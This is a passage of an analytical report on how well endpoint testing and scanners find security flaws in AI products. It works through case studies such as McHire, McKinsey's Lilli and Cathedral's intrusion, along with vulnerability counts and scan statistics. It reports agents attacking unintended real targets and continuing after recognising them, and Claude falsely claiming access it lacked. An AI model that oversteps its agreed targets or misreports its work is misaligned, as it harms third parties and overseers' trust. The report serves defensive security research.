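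Repeated tries may not be independent. Some products store a reply and return it when they receive the same question, so 100 tries may amount to one. A website might also block a visitor after several suspicious messages, so later tries would never reach the model.

An average over many prompts can also hide whether a few prompts account for all the successes. Suppose 2% of a scanner's attempts succeed. Every prompt might work 2% of the time, or two prompts in a hundred might work every time and the others never. In the second case, sending one randomly chosen prompt 100 times has only a 2% chance of finding the flaw, while sending all 100 prompts once is certain to find it. Testers don't know in advance which case they are in, so it makes sense to try many different prompts first and then repeat the ones that came closest to working.

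### What false alarms do to the results

More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a scanner collects 1,000 replies, of which 20 are real failures. Suppose also that the judge misses 37% of real failures, which may be what the worst result in the 2024 comparison means, and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, a figure chosen for illustration. The judge will catch about 13 of the 20 failures and raise about 49 false alarms, so only about one in five of the 62 failures in the report will be real.

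The scanner will also report an overall failure rate of 6.2% when the true rate is 2%. For a chatbot that fails half the time, the same judge would report 34%, because it would miss 185 real failures and add only 25 false ones. Because the judge overstates the failure rate of good chatbots and understates that of bad ones, a company that uses it to compare two products will underestimate the difference between them.

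A chatbot that never failed would still get a report listing about 50 failures. If a tester repeats one harmless prompt 100 times, the chance of at least one false alarm from this judge is above 99%. Repeating prompts makes rare flaws likely to show up, but somebody has to check the replies to keep false alarms out of the report.

Some flaws avoid this problem because they leave evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. In a case like Lenovo's, the tester can check whether a request arrived at their server. For a leaked system prompt, the scanner can ask again in new conversations and compare the texts. Rerunning a flagged prompt is less helpful for offensive or forbidden content, because a judge that misclassified one reply may well misclassify a similar one.

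For that kind of content, a person can read the 62 flagged replies in about an hour and discard the false alarms. The seven real failures that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the 938 replies that passed. Someone who read 100 of the passed replies at random would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one failure.

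## Ordinary web flaws behind AI products, and which tools could find them

The search that found DeepSeek's open database took so few steps that it is hard to tell whether people or software did it. Some other flaws behind AI products took more steps to find, and for each step one can ask whether a tool following a fixed procedure would have taken it.

### McHire

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot built by Paradox.ai. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry (2025) looked at the site after seeing complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. Their account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, describes a manual review that took a few hours.

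The researchers first tested McHire as ordinary applicants. They tried prompt injection on its chatbot, Olivia, but it seemed to choose from preset replies, and they found nothing of interest in the API routes for applicants. A prompt scanner would probably have reported no flaws in McHire.

Restaurant owners had a separate login page, which steered them towards McDonald's sign-on system but also had a small link for Paradox staff. Carroll and Curry followed the link, entered 123456 as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. The restaurant's only employees were Paradox staff, so the login by itself exposed very little.

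The researchers then applied for a job at the test restaurant and opened their application from the restaurant's side. Their browser requested the application by its number, roughly 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's name, contact details and answers, and a token for logging in as that person. The server was missing an object-level check, which would have confirmed that the test restaurant was entitled to see the record.

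That number is evidently the source of headlines such as SecurityWeek's *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications*. It is best treated as an upper limit on the number of people affected, because someone who applied to three restaurants may have three records. In a blog post quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox said that the records were chats, not job applications, and that the researchers had viewed and downloaded only five containing candidates' information. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's cited the same five records as evidence that the effect was limited. But the count was that low because the researchers held back, and an intruder could have kept lowering the record number to see more.

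A fixed tool would probably have caught the default login, since trying common passwords is an old and easily automated check. The tool would still have had to follow the small link and try the same string as both username and password. The login therefore fits under "found by hand where a fixed tool would have sufficed", with some doubt. Paradox said that nobody had used the test account since 2019 and that its annual penetration tests had missed it. If professional testers overlooked the account for years, we can't assume that any scanner would have found it.

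Finding the missing object-level check required an adaptive prober, for the same reason as finding the missing check in the furniture shop's order tool. A prober could have confirmed the flaw without opening a stranger's record by applying to a real restaurant with invented details and then requesting that application from the test account.

The public can't normally open a restaurant account, so the default login also let outsiders reach the second flaw. A fixed tool that found only the login would have reported access to a test restaurant with no real applicants. Someone might reasonably have given that report a low priority, even though fixing the login would also have kept outsiders out of the applicants' records.

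Carroll and Curry found no published address for reporting flaws, so they emailed people at the companies until they reached the right ones. The default login stopped working within two hours of their report on 30 June 2025, and Paradox confirmed the next day that it had fixed both flaws.

### Lilli

Staff at the consultancy McKinsey use an internal assistant called Lilli to search the firm's documents and discuss their work. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells AI agents that test systems by attacking them, used its agent to attack Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and could read and change Lilli's main database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

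The agent first found Lilli's API documentation, which was open to the public and listed more than 200 endpoints. Twenty-two of them accepted requests without a login, including one that saved users' searches to the database.

A request to an endpoint like this carries pairs of field names and values, such as "search" and "airline mergers". Lilli's software safely passed the values to the database separately from the command, so that the database would treat them only as text. But it put the field names straight into the command, so an outsider could send a field name that changed what the database did. This is called SQL injection. D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the usual protection for values doesn't work for the names of tables and columns. Developers normally check those against a list of permitted names.

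The database's error messages repeated the field names the agent had sent, which suggested an injection flaw. The agent then made fifteen more attempts, using each error message to learn more about the command, until the database returned live data.

CodeWall also ran the web application scanner ZAP against Lilli, and ZAP didn't find the flaw. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed it for more than two years. A likely explanation, from the sceptical commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, is that most testing tools concentrate on values and neglect field names.

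ZAP's failure to find the injection flaw is more surprising than its failure to find broken access control, a limitation its makers acknowledge, because injection is one of the main things web application scanners look for. But this was a single test by CodeWall, which sells an alternative and doesn't describe how it configured ZAP. If ZAP didn't have the API documentation, it might never have reached the faulty endpoint, and the miss would then be due to its crawling rather than its detection rules.

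Fixed tools could have found the earlier steps. Hou and colleagues tested model servers by sending requests to documented routes without logging in, and the same method would have found Lilli's 22 open endpoints. A person would still have had to decide which were open by mistake, since some endpoints, such as a login page, have to accept requests from people who haven't logged in. Requiring a login on the faulty endpoint would have kept outsiders from reaching the injection flaw, even if nobody knew about the flaw. McKinsey closed all the unauthenticated endpoints on 2 March, the day after CodeWall's report.

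An adaptive probing tool found Lilli's injection flaw. CodeWall says that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target and that no person was involved in the attack. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public policies on reporting flaws, so in his account people played a slightly larger part.

### What CodeWall showed

CodeWall says the database exposed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an intruder could have changed the instructions Lilli followed when answering McKinsey's consultants. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any.

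McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the flaw within hours. It said its investigation with an outside forensics firm found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party.

The sceptical commentary accepts that the flaw was probably real but says that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between the data its agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied. CodeWall published no requests or screenshots of the data, and its totals might be counts of database rows that nobody read. The commentary also questions the two-hour claim, because extracting data through an injection flaw is usually slow, though detailed error messages can speed it up. D'Angelo, whose company makes the prompt scanner promptfoo, agrees that the public evidence doesn't prove the totals.

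CodeWall's account and McKinsey's are compatible, because an agent can count the rows in a table and retrieve one employee's identifier without opening a client's file. Price also said that McKinsey's staff had read and amended CodeWall's post before publication. This makes the main claims less likely to be false, but McKinsey didn't necessarily endorse every number. On this evidence, an outsider could probably have read a large number of confidential chats, but nobody is known to have done so.

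D'Angelo calls the case an ordinary application-security failure that reached an AI system, because the agent never had to trick the model. He thinks AI mainly affected the possible damage, since anyone who could write to the database could also change the model's behaviour. Lilli's flaw was a product flaw in the same sense as DeepSeek's open database, but an intruder could have altered Lilli's answers.

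### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded the company months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents exploited third-party software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, HR and IT. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's models. Much of the public information comes from the Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report.

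Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the systems held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

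The Post asked Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. He said the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but that every company struggles with this.

The 12-hour figure may cover only the successful part of Cathedral's search. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral also has a commercial interest in reporting a short time. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, notes that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it.

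The intrusion doesn't belong in a count of AI product flaws. The flaws were in business software that a company with no AI products might also use, and customers don't reach Claude through it. The intrusion also can't be given a reach grade based on what a fixed tool would have found, because neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the software or described the flaws. A scanner could easily have detected a known flaw in an outdated version, but finding a new flaw might have required an agent. It is also unclear whether Cathedral's staff or its agents decided to switch to the outside software, and that decision may have been the most important step.

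### Azure AI Foundry

Azure AI Foundry is a Microsoft platform for building and running AI applications. According to the entry for 18 September 2026 in PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, missing authentication in the platform allowed an attacker without a login to gain privileges over the network. The flaw had a severity rating of 10 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. The entry omits who found the flaw, which endpoint it affected and what request would have triggered it.

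The rating gives some indirect evidence. In early September, Microsoft gave a score of 10 to a similar flaw in another service, Azure AI Language. Lutra Security's *Azure AI Language Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) shows from the score's breakdown that an attacker could exploit that flaw over the network, without an account, special conditions or action by anyone else. On the version of the scale that Microsoft used there, a flaw can't score 10 unless all four are true. If Microsoft used the same version for Foundry, the flaw there probably met the access and trigger conditions for reach.

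Recognition and the prior check remain unknown. "Missing authentication" also describes DeepSeek's open database, but that database ran on ClickHouse, a public program with documented ports and commands. The Foundry flaw may have involved an internal function that nobody outside Microsoft knew existed, or one that customers used every day. CIRCL's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) records an earlier flaw in the same platform, from May, and marks it as automatable. As with EchoLeak, that label doesn't mean a scanner could have discovered the flaw.

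The record therefore suggests that an outsider could have exploited the September flaw, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have found it. Outsiders can't test the old version to find out, because Microsoft has changed the service.

Another flaw listed in PointGuard AI's tracker has a clearer history. In April, Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave eavesdropped on Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent that looks after customers' cloud systems. As an outsider, he used about 15 lines of Python and a free Azure account, which anyone could open, to see the agent's operations and live credentials. The flaw probably belongs under "needs an adaptive prober", since we can infer little from the program's length about how long he took to work out what to write.

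### What adaptive probers change

An adaptive prober can work without a ready-made check, but it still needs a response that reveals the flaw. Lilli's error messages were unusually good evidence because they repeated the field names. If the server had returned the same short error every time, the agent would have had to rely on subtler signs, such as response time.

Developers can also update fixed tools to find new kinds of flaws. Now that CodeWall has described the flaw in Lilli, ZAP's developers could write a rule that puts test strings into field names. A fixed tool could then find the next flaw of this kind, although it could not have found Lilli's when CodeWall tested Lilli.

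At $20 a run, a company could test its product after every change, whereas Paradox had penetration tests once a year. But $20 is the cost of one successful attack, and CodeWall doesn't say how many other organisations its agent tried. If it failed on nineteen others at the same price, finding one such flaw would cost $400, which would still be cheap. The number of failures matters more for judging how often such agents succeed, which readers can't estimate when a company publishes only its best result.

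Endpoint testing can't find some weaknesses, however well the requests are chosen. In June 2025, shortly before Carroll and Curry reported the McHire flaws, malware on a Paradox developer's personal computer stole hundreds of passwords. Krebs on Security found that the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password on Paradox accounts for several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked. Testing the hiring website would not have revealed the infection, and anyone who logged in with a stolen password would have looked like the developer.

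A prober could in theory have guessed the password. Trying all ten million seven-digit numbers at one per second would take about 116 days, and many login pages would block the attempt long before that. Software can test them almost instantly only if someone has already stolen the encrypted passwords from the server.

Cathedral reportedly failed for days, but that is also only weak evidence that Anthropic's own software has no flaws. Another agent, or the same one with a better starting point, might find something, as ARTEMIS did when its developers gave it hints.

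### Permission and false findings

It isn't always clear what a company has permitted testers to do. Price argues that McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws amounted to explicit authorisation. But according to the sceptical commentary, such a policy doesn't give blanket permission to explore a live database, and nobody has confirmed that Lilli was within its scope. In Cathedral's case, Anthropic could invite researchers to test its own systems, but it could hardly give permission on behalf of the companies whose software it used.

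Permission also limits what fixed tools can find in practice. A researcher can request a list of models from thousands of Ollama servers, but trying 123456 on thousands of login pages means entering accounts without permission, which may be a crime. A fixed tool would have been enough to find McHire's default login, but Paradox and its contractors were best placed to run it.

An agent can also attack systems outside the agreed targets by mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them connected. In one case, according to GovTech, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows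 of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. The Deep View reports that none of the three organisations had noticed. Written instructions are evidently not enough to keep an agent on the agreed targets, so it would be safer to block its network access to everything else.

Probers also report access they don't have. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein on hackers who had used Claude to attack companies. Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it hadn't, so the hackers had to check its work. A company testing its own product can check more easily by putting an invented customer in the database, leaving the name out of the prober's instructions, and seeing whether it appears in the report.

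## How much of the disclosed record endpoint testing covers

The share of disclosed flaws that endpoint testing covers depends heavily on which list of flaws is used. The candidates are the CVE catalogue, GitHub's advisories for open-source software, lists of AI incidents, and researchers' own reports. Each contains flaws that the others lack.

### What each list leaves out

The CVE catalogue is mainly for software that people install and update, so it contains few flaws in hosted services and hardly any misconfigurations. Microsoft assigns CVE numbers to some flaws, such as EchoLeak, in services it runs itself. But a company can also fix a flaw in its own service without publishing anything.

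GitHub, a code-sharing site, publishes advisories about flaws in open-source packages. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 of these advisories by the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list. They found none about leaked system prompts, which they think may be a gap in reporting. One likely reason is that advisories describe packages anyone can install, while a system prompt usually belongs to a single company's chatbot.

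Incident lists include hosted services, but their editors choose the cases. OWASP calls the cases in its 2026 round-ups "selected". Its earlier round-up for the second quarter of 2025 relied on online sources and direct reports, so it would miss a leak that nobody reported. That list also includes both a jailbreak of GPT-4.1 and a scam in which criminals used a faked voice against banks. The scam doesn't belong in a count of product flaws because it was a crime that used AI.

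Larger collections are less selective. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, has more than 7,000 entries. The corpus behind OWASP's 2026 list of risks is about as large, but it comes from public vulnerability databases, so it probably omits many of the hosted services and misconfigurations that the CVE catalogue also omits.

Researchers' own reports fill part of this gap, because a company like Wiz can describe an open database even if the flaw has no CVE number. But most of these researchers work for companies that sell a way to find or prevent the flaws they report, so they have much more reason to publish what their tools found than what their tools missed. Vendors also contribute to lists that other organisations run. One is ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The security company Trend Micro promoted its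 contribution to ATLAS as "both rare and highly impactful".

Some published reports describe flaws that don't exist. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* says that most of that quarter's write-ups about flaws in Microsoft Exchange and SharePoint were AI-generated fakes, some of which came with malware. Anyone who compiles a list from blog posts therefore has to check that each flaw was real.

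### Counts of AI-related vulnerabilities

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at Trend Micro's TrendAI brand, counts 6,086 AI-related flaws from 2018 to 2025. The 2,130 from 2025 make up 4.4% of that year's CVEs. The researchers searched 330,239 CVEs for keywords and had a language model check the matches.

The count of 6,086 flaws uses a broad definition of AI. Just over half (51.4%) concern graphics chips and the software that runs them, such as Nvidia's drivers. Most of these are memory errors that help someone who can already run programs on a machine take fuller control of it. If endpoint testing can't reach any of these hardware flaws from outside, it could cover at most 49% of the total. The real share is probably much lower, because many of the flaws in machine-learning frameworks take effect only when somebody loads a malicious model file.

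Only 664 of the flaws that Girnus and colleagues studied, or 11%, have a recorded type of weakness. Cross-site scripting is the most common, with 62 flaws, followed by code injection, with 45. Those two, together with command injection, path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder) and server-side request forgery (tricking a server into sending requests), account for up to 212 of the 664, or about a third. Web application scanners have rules for all five types, but a scanner would not necessarily have found each flaw. The other 89% of the flaws may not divide up in the same way.

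The API-security company Wallarm counted 2,185 AI-related vulnerabilities for 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Surfaces Higher Correlation Between API and AI Security*. That is nearly the same as TrendAI's total, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Wallarm started from 67,058 published vulnerabilities and TrendAI from 48,164, and Wallarm found 315 that involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whereas TrendAI found 95 in MCP servers. TrendAI also presumably misclassified seven flaws as MCP flaws. It gives a total of 102, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024, so the other seven would have to be older than MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

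The number of AI flaws reported depends heavily on how AI software is defined. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* counts 935 flaws in AI services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 in the earlier quarter, whereas TrendAI's total for 2025 averages more than 500 a quarter. Kaspersky evidently counts far fewer kinds of software as AI, in a category that covers language models, AI tools and plugins.

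In every quarter since the start of 2025, the largest single category of flaws Kaspersky found in AI software was flaws of undetermined type, so its figures don't show how many endpoint testing could have found. The main problems it did identify were weak access control, badly implemented logins and permissions, and injection, which testers often find from outside.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used several AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, with some agents proposing labels and others criticising them. The agents labelled 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and the rest involved attacks on AI itself. TrendAI's yearly figures for the same period work out to 3.3% of CVEs, about twice Maugeri's rate.

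All these counts also depend on where people have looked for flaws. AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's audit of one framework, TensorFlow. In the second quarter of 2026, more than 200 CVEs were in one product, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Kaspersky also credits AI tools with finding many more flaws than before, so a tenfold rise in recorded flaws doesn't mean that AI software became ten times less secure.

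### How often the model is part of the exploit

Shifat and colleagues started with 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms such as "gpt" or "langchain". After checking the packages, they excluded 35 advisories about software with no real connection to language models. They sampled 100 of the remaining 260, and two people labelled each advisory independently.

Of the 100 advisories, 44 were labeled as supply-chain risk, 20 as excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom to act), and 18 as prompt injection. Thirty-seven had more than one label. The underlying programming mistakes were familiar, mainly injection and unsafe loading of data. Six of the supply-chain advisories described an important function that required no login. An exposure scanner can often detect this kind of flaw once it has the route.

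Readers can't tell from a prompt injection label whether an attack would still work without the model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, using 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source components from the target list of Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Five security researchers traced how an attacker's input would travel through the software. They judged that 116 of the flaws were related to language models, and that only 41 required a model to do something as part of the attack.

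That is 1.4% of the original 2,888. Ma and colleagues excluded cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be somewhat higher. They say a model was a necessary part of the exploit for only 11 of the 1,229 flaws in an earlier collection.

Both sides of the argument over endpoint testing can cite this result. Most recorded flaws in AI software are conventional, and some are the kind ordinary scanners look for. But an open-source component has no customer chatbot to jailbreak, so the flaws that worry critics most may be rare in this record because nobody reports them there.

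In 20 of the 41 flaws, the model produced code or an expression that the surrounding software ran. One was in Langroid, a toolkit for building AI agents. An attacker could get the agent to put a malicious expression into one field of a query plan, and a data-analysis library would evaluate it. A prompt scanner that checks only the reply could easily miss this. A tester might catch it by having the injected code contact a server they control, as in the Lenovo case, but would first have to guess that the software runs what the model writes.

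### Remote, in one request and without a login

Wallarm classified 11,053 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 as API flaws. According to Security Boulevard, 99% of these were remotely exploitable, 97% needed a single request, and 59% required no login. These percentages don't necessarily measure what outside testing can find, even though 786 of the AI-related flaws were also API flaws.

At least 55% of the API flaws must have been exploitable from outside with one request and no login, even if no flaw lacked more than one of these three properties. If the 786 AI-related API flaws were typical, between about 430 and 460 of them had all three, or roughly a fifth of Wallarm's AI-related total. Some of the other 1,399 AI-related flaws may have had the same properties, but Wallarm's percentages don't cover them.

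These figures measure how easy an attack is for someone who already knows what to send. They are relevant to the access and trigger conditions for reach, but not to recognition or the prior check.

Suppose the furniture shop's API has 200 routes with ten fields each, and a scanner has 50 test strings. Trying every string in every field takes 100,000 requests, or about 83 minutes at 20 requests a second. If a flaw appears only when two fields on the same route both contain the right strings, the scanner has 22.5 million combinations to try, which would take 13 days. An attacker who already knows the right fields and strings needs one request in either case. Someone reading the source code might also quickly notice which two fields matter, and the CVE entry would still describe the flaw as remotely exploitable.

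Recognising a flaw can be harder than triggering it. Kaspersky describes a flaw in Open WebUI that let users with read-only access to a channel pin messages in it. The attack was an ordinary request that the server accepted, so a scanner could report it as a flaw only if it had information that the user wasn't allowed to pin messages.

Another flaw, in OpenClaw, could be exploited without a login, but only if a user opened a link. OpenClaw's web interface would connect to whatever address the link specified and send the user's access token there. A tester could act as both attacker and user on their own copy of OpenClaw, but an exposure scanner checking other people's installations would not detect the flaw.

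Testers can also reach some flaws that require a login. In Dify, a platform for building AI applications, a logged-in user could craft a web address that led to internal interfaces meant only for the system. A tester with an ordinary account could look for that. The 59% figure therefore understates the share of flaws an outsider can reach, though a scanner would find less than 59%.

### Grading one list

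The OWASP project has published a round-up of AI security incidents for each of the first three quarters of 2026. The one for 1 January to 11 April is a reasonable list to grade because it covers both hosted services and installed software, and OWASP doesn't sell scanners. Claw Times names the eight incidents in that round-up, and SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* gives more detail on three of them. The list was chosen before the incidents were graded. OWASP doesn't assign reach grades, so the grades in the table are this report's own.

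| Incident | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Mexican government agencies | Doubtful | The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as tools. A prober could test how readily the models help, but the agencies' own systems were not AI products. |
| OpenClaw deletes a user's inbox | Doubtful | A tester could give the agent a test mailbox, but might never recreate the conditions that led to the deletion. |
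| Data leak by Meta's internal agent | Out of reach from outside | Outsiders can't open an account on an internal agent. |
| "Double Agent" in Google's Vertex AI | Needs an adaptive prober | A customer can create an agent and explore what its default permissions allow. |
| Claude Code source leak and malware lures | Out of reach from outside | Claude Code's responses wouldn't reveal a leak of its source code or a malware campaign that exploits the news. |
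| Mercor and LiteLLM | Out of reach from outside | Somebody had tampered with versions of LiteLLM, a tool that Mercor, an AI data company, used. |
| Attacks on Flowise through CVE-2025-59528 | Needs an adaptive prober | Discovering the flaw meant finding a configuration setting that let outsiders run code. |
| GrafanaGhost | Needs an adaptive prober | A tester needs a copy of Grafana, a monitoring program, and has to plant instructions for its AI assistant to read. |

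Some kind of outside testing found or could have found three of the eight incidents. Counting both doubtful cases raises the number to five, so the share is between 38% and 63%. Leaving out the Mexican breach, on the grounds that it wasn't a flaw in an AI product, gives three or four out of seven, or 43% to 57%.

Fixed tools do much worse, since none of the eight clearly belongs under "found by a tool" or "found by hand where a fixed tool would have sufficed". The best candidate is Flowise, whose flaw already had a CVE number from 2025 when the round-up listed attacks on it. A scanner with a check for that CVE could have detected vulnerable installations, though this is different from discovering the flaw. Counting Flowise would bring the share for fixed tools to one in eight.

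The Vertex AI grade is also debatable. Google's customers run their agents inside its cloud, so a tester who creates one does more than send requests to an endpoint. It seems fair to count this as outside testing because any customer can do it without seeing Google's source code. A stricter definition would put the incident out of reach of endpoint testing and lower the bottom of the range to two in eight, or 25%.

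SC Media reports that OWASP's researchers attribute many of the risks to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and poor design. Outsiders often can't see a company's internal permissions, so even simple flaws of this kind can be hard for them to find. The Meta incident reportedly came from a privilege or configuration failure, the same broad category as DeepSeek's open database, but Meta's agent was not on the public internet as the database was.

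### How the share changes with the list

With only eight incidents, each one moves the share by 12.5 percentage points. OWASP's round-up for the second quarter adds six cases in which ordinary inputs or delegated access led to security problems. If endpoint testing could have found all six, the combined share would be between 64% and 79%. If it could have found none, the share would be between 21% and 36%. The description suggests that several would need an adaptive prober, so the combined share is more likely to rise than fall.

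The share is much higher among flaws that researchers reported. Ten cases are well known: Bing Chat, the Chevrolet dealership, DPD, Eurostar, Lenovo, DeepSeek, Moltbook, McHire, Lilli and EchoLeak. Outside testing could find the flaws in the first nine, and in EchoLeak too if the tester had the necessary accounts. A fixed tool would probably have been enough for four of the ten, or five if McHire's default login counts as the flaw. The share is so high because people outside the companies found all ten flaws, so the list could hardly include one that outsiders can't find.

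Counting individual deployments would raise the share further, because the thousands of Ollama servers that scanners have found would far outnumber the eight OWASP incidents.

MITRE's ATLAS would be another reasonable choice, but anyone who grades it has to specify the version. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies as of October 2025, and EC-Council (2026), which trains security professionals, puts the number at 57 as of August 2026. ATLAS also mixes real attacks with demonstrations. In the ShadowRay case, attackers stole computing time through a flaw in Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Another case is Morris II, an experimental worm that spreads through AI email assistants. MITRE (2024) labels it an exercise, so a grader interested only in actual harm would leave it out.

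MITRE has since added labels that show where a technique has been used. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels don't show how anyone discovered the flaw. Some realized attacks involve flaws that an outside tester could not find, as when criminals tamper with a package before anyone installs it.

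The OWASP range of 38% to 63% is a better guide than the ten researchers' cases, because OWASP didn't require flaws to be easy to find from outside. But its selection is small and newsworthy, so it would be wrong to apply the range to products in general or to the CVE catalogue, where hardware alone may put half the AI-related flaws out of reach of endpoint testing.

### What a clean scan shows

A company that scans its own product wants to know how likely the product is to have a serious flaw if the scan finds nothing. That depends on how likely a flaw was before the scan, what share of such flaws the scanner can reach, and what share of those it detects.

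In a hypothetical set of 100 products, 50 have one serious flaw each. The scanner can reach half of those flaws, or 25, and detects 80% of the ones it can reach, or 20. The other 80 products get a clean scan, but 30 of them have a flaw that the scanner missed. A product with a clean scan therefore has a 37.5% chance (30 out of 80) of having a serious flaw, down from 50% before the scan.

In general, if p is the chance of a serious flaw before the scan, r the share of flaws within reach and d the share of those that the scanner detects, the chance after a clean scan is

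p(1 − rd) / (1 − prd).

| Chance before the scan | Flaws within reach | Reachable flaws detected | Chance after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 47.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 13.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 70.6% |

Extending the scanner's reach lowers the chance more than perfecting its detection does. If half of the flaws are out of reach, a scanner that detects every reachable flaw lowers the chance only to about 33%. Extending its reach to 90% of flaws, with detection still at 80%, lowers it to about 22%. A company in this position would do better to give its testers customer accounts and a test mailbox than to buy a slightly more accurate scanner.

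Running the same scan again has the same limit. If the second run has an independent 80% chance of detecting each reachable flaw, the two runs detect 96% of them, and the chance of a serious flaw after two clean scans is 34.2%. If the scanner misses a flaw because it has no rule for it, the second run will miss it too.

A clean scan is better evidence about the flaws that the scanner can reach. In the example, 25 of the 100 products had a reachable flaw before the scan. Only five of the 80 products with clean results do, so the chance of a reachable flaw falls from 25% to about 6%. The chance of an unreachable flaw rises from 25% to 31%, because the scan has removed products with reachable flaws from the group. A clean scan for open databases can therefore be good evidence that a product has no open database, but very poor evidence about what its support staff can see.

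False alarms don't change these results if they are equally common in products with and without flaws, because they reduce the number of clean scans in both groups by the same proportion. But reviewing them takes time, and a company that gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a real finding.

The calculation also assumes that each flawed product has only one serious flaw. If flawed products have three, and the scanner has an independent 40% chance of finding each, it will miss all three only 21.6% of the time. A clean scan would then lower the chance that the product is flawed from 50% to about 18%. Flaws often occur together, as at McHire, where the default login and the missing object-level check were on the same site. But the scanner may miss them for the same reason, such as a page it cannot open.

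If the OWASP grades are used for the share of flaws within reach and the other inputs stay the same, the chance that a product has a flaw is still between 33% and 41% after a clean scan. Those inputs assume adaptive probers and testers with suitable accounts. If a fixed tool can reach only one flaw in eight, a clean scan lowers the chance from 50% to 47%. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because flaws that outsiders can find are more likely to become public, and the flaws still hidden in a company's product may be harder to reach than the listed ones.

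## Whether the flaws within reach are the ones attackers use

Researchers publicized DeepSeek's open database, Moltbook's readable tables and McHire's default login, but there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them. A disclosed flaw may never have attracted an attacker, and even one that strangers have probed may not have harmed anyone. Asking the furniture shop's model server which models it has is a probe, while then running one for a week at the shop's expense causes a loss. People on both sides of the argument about endpoint testing often count disclosures, probes and losses all as attacks.

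### What decoys recorded

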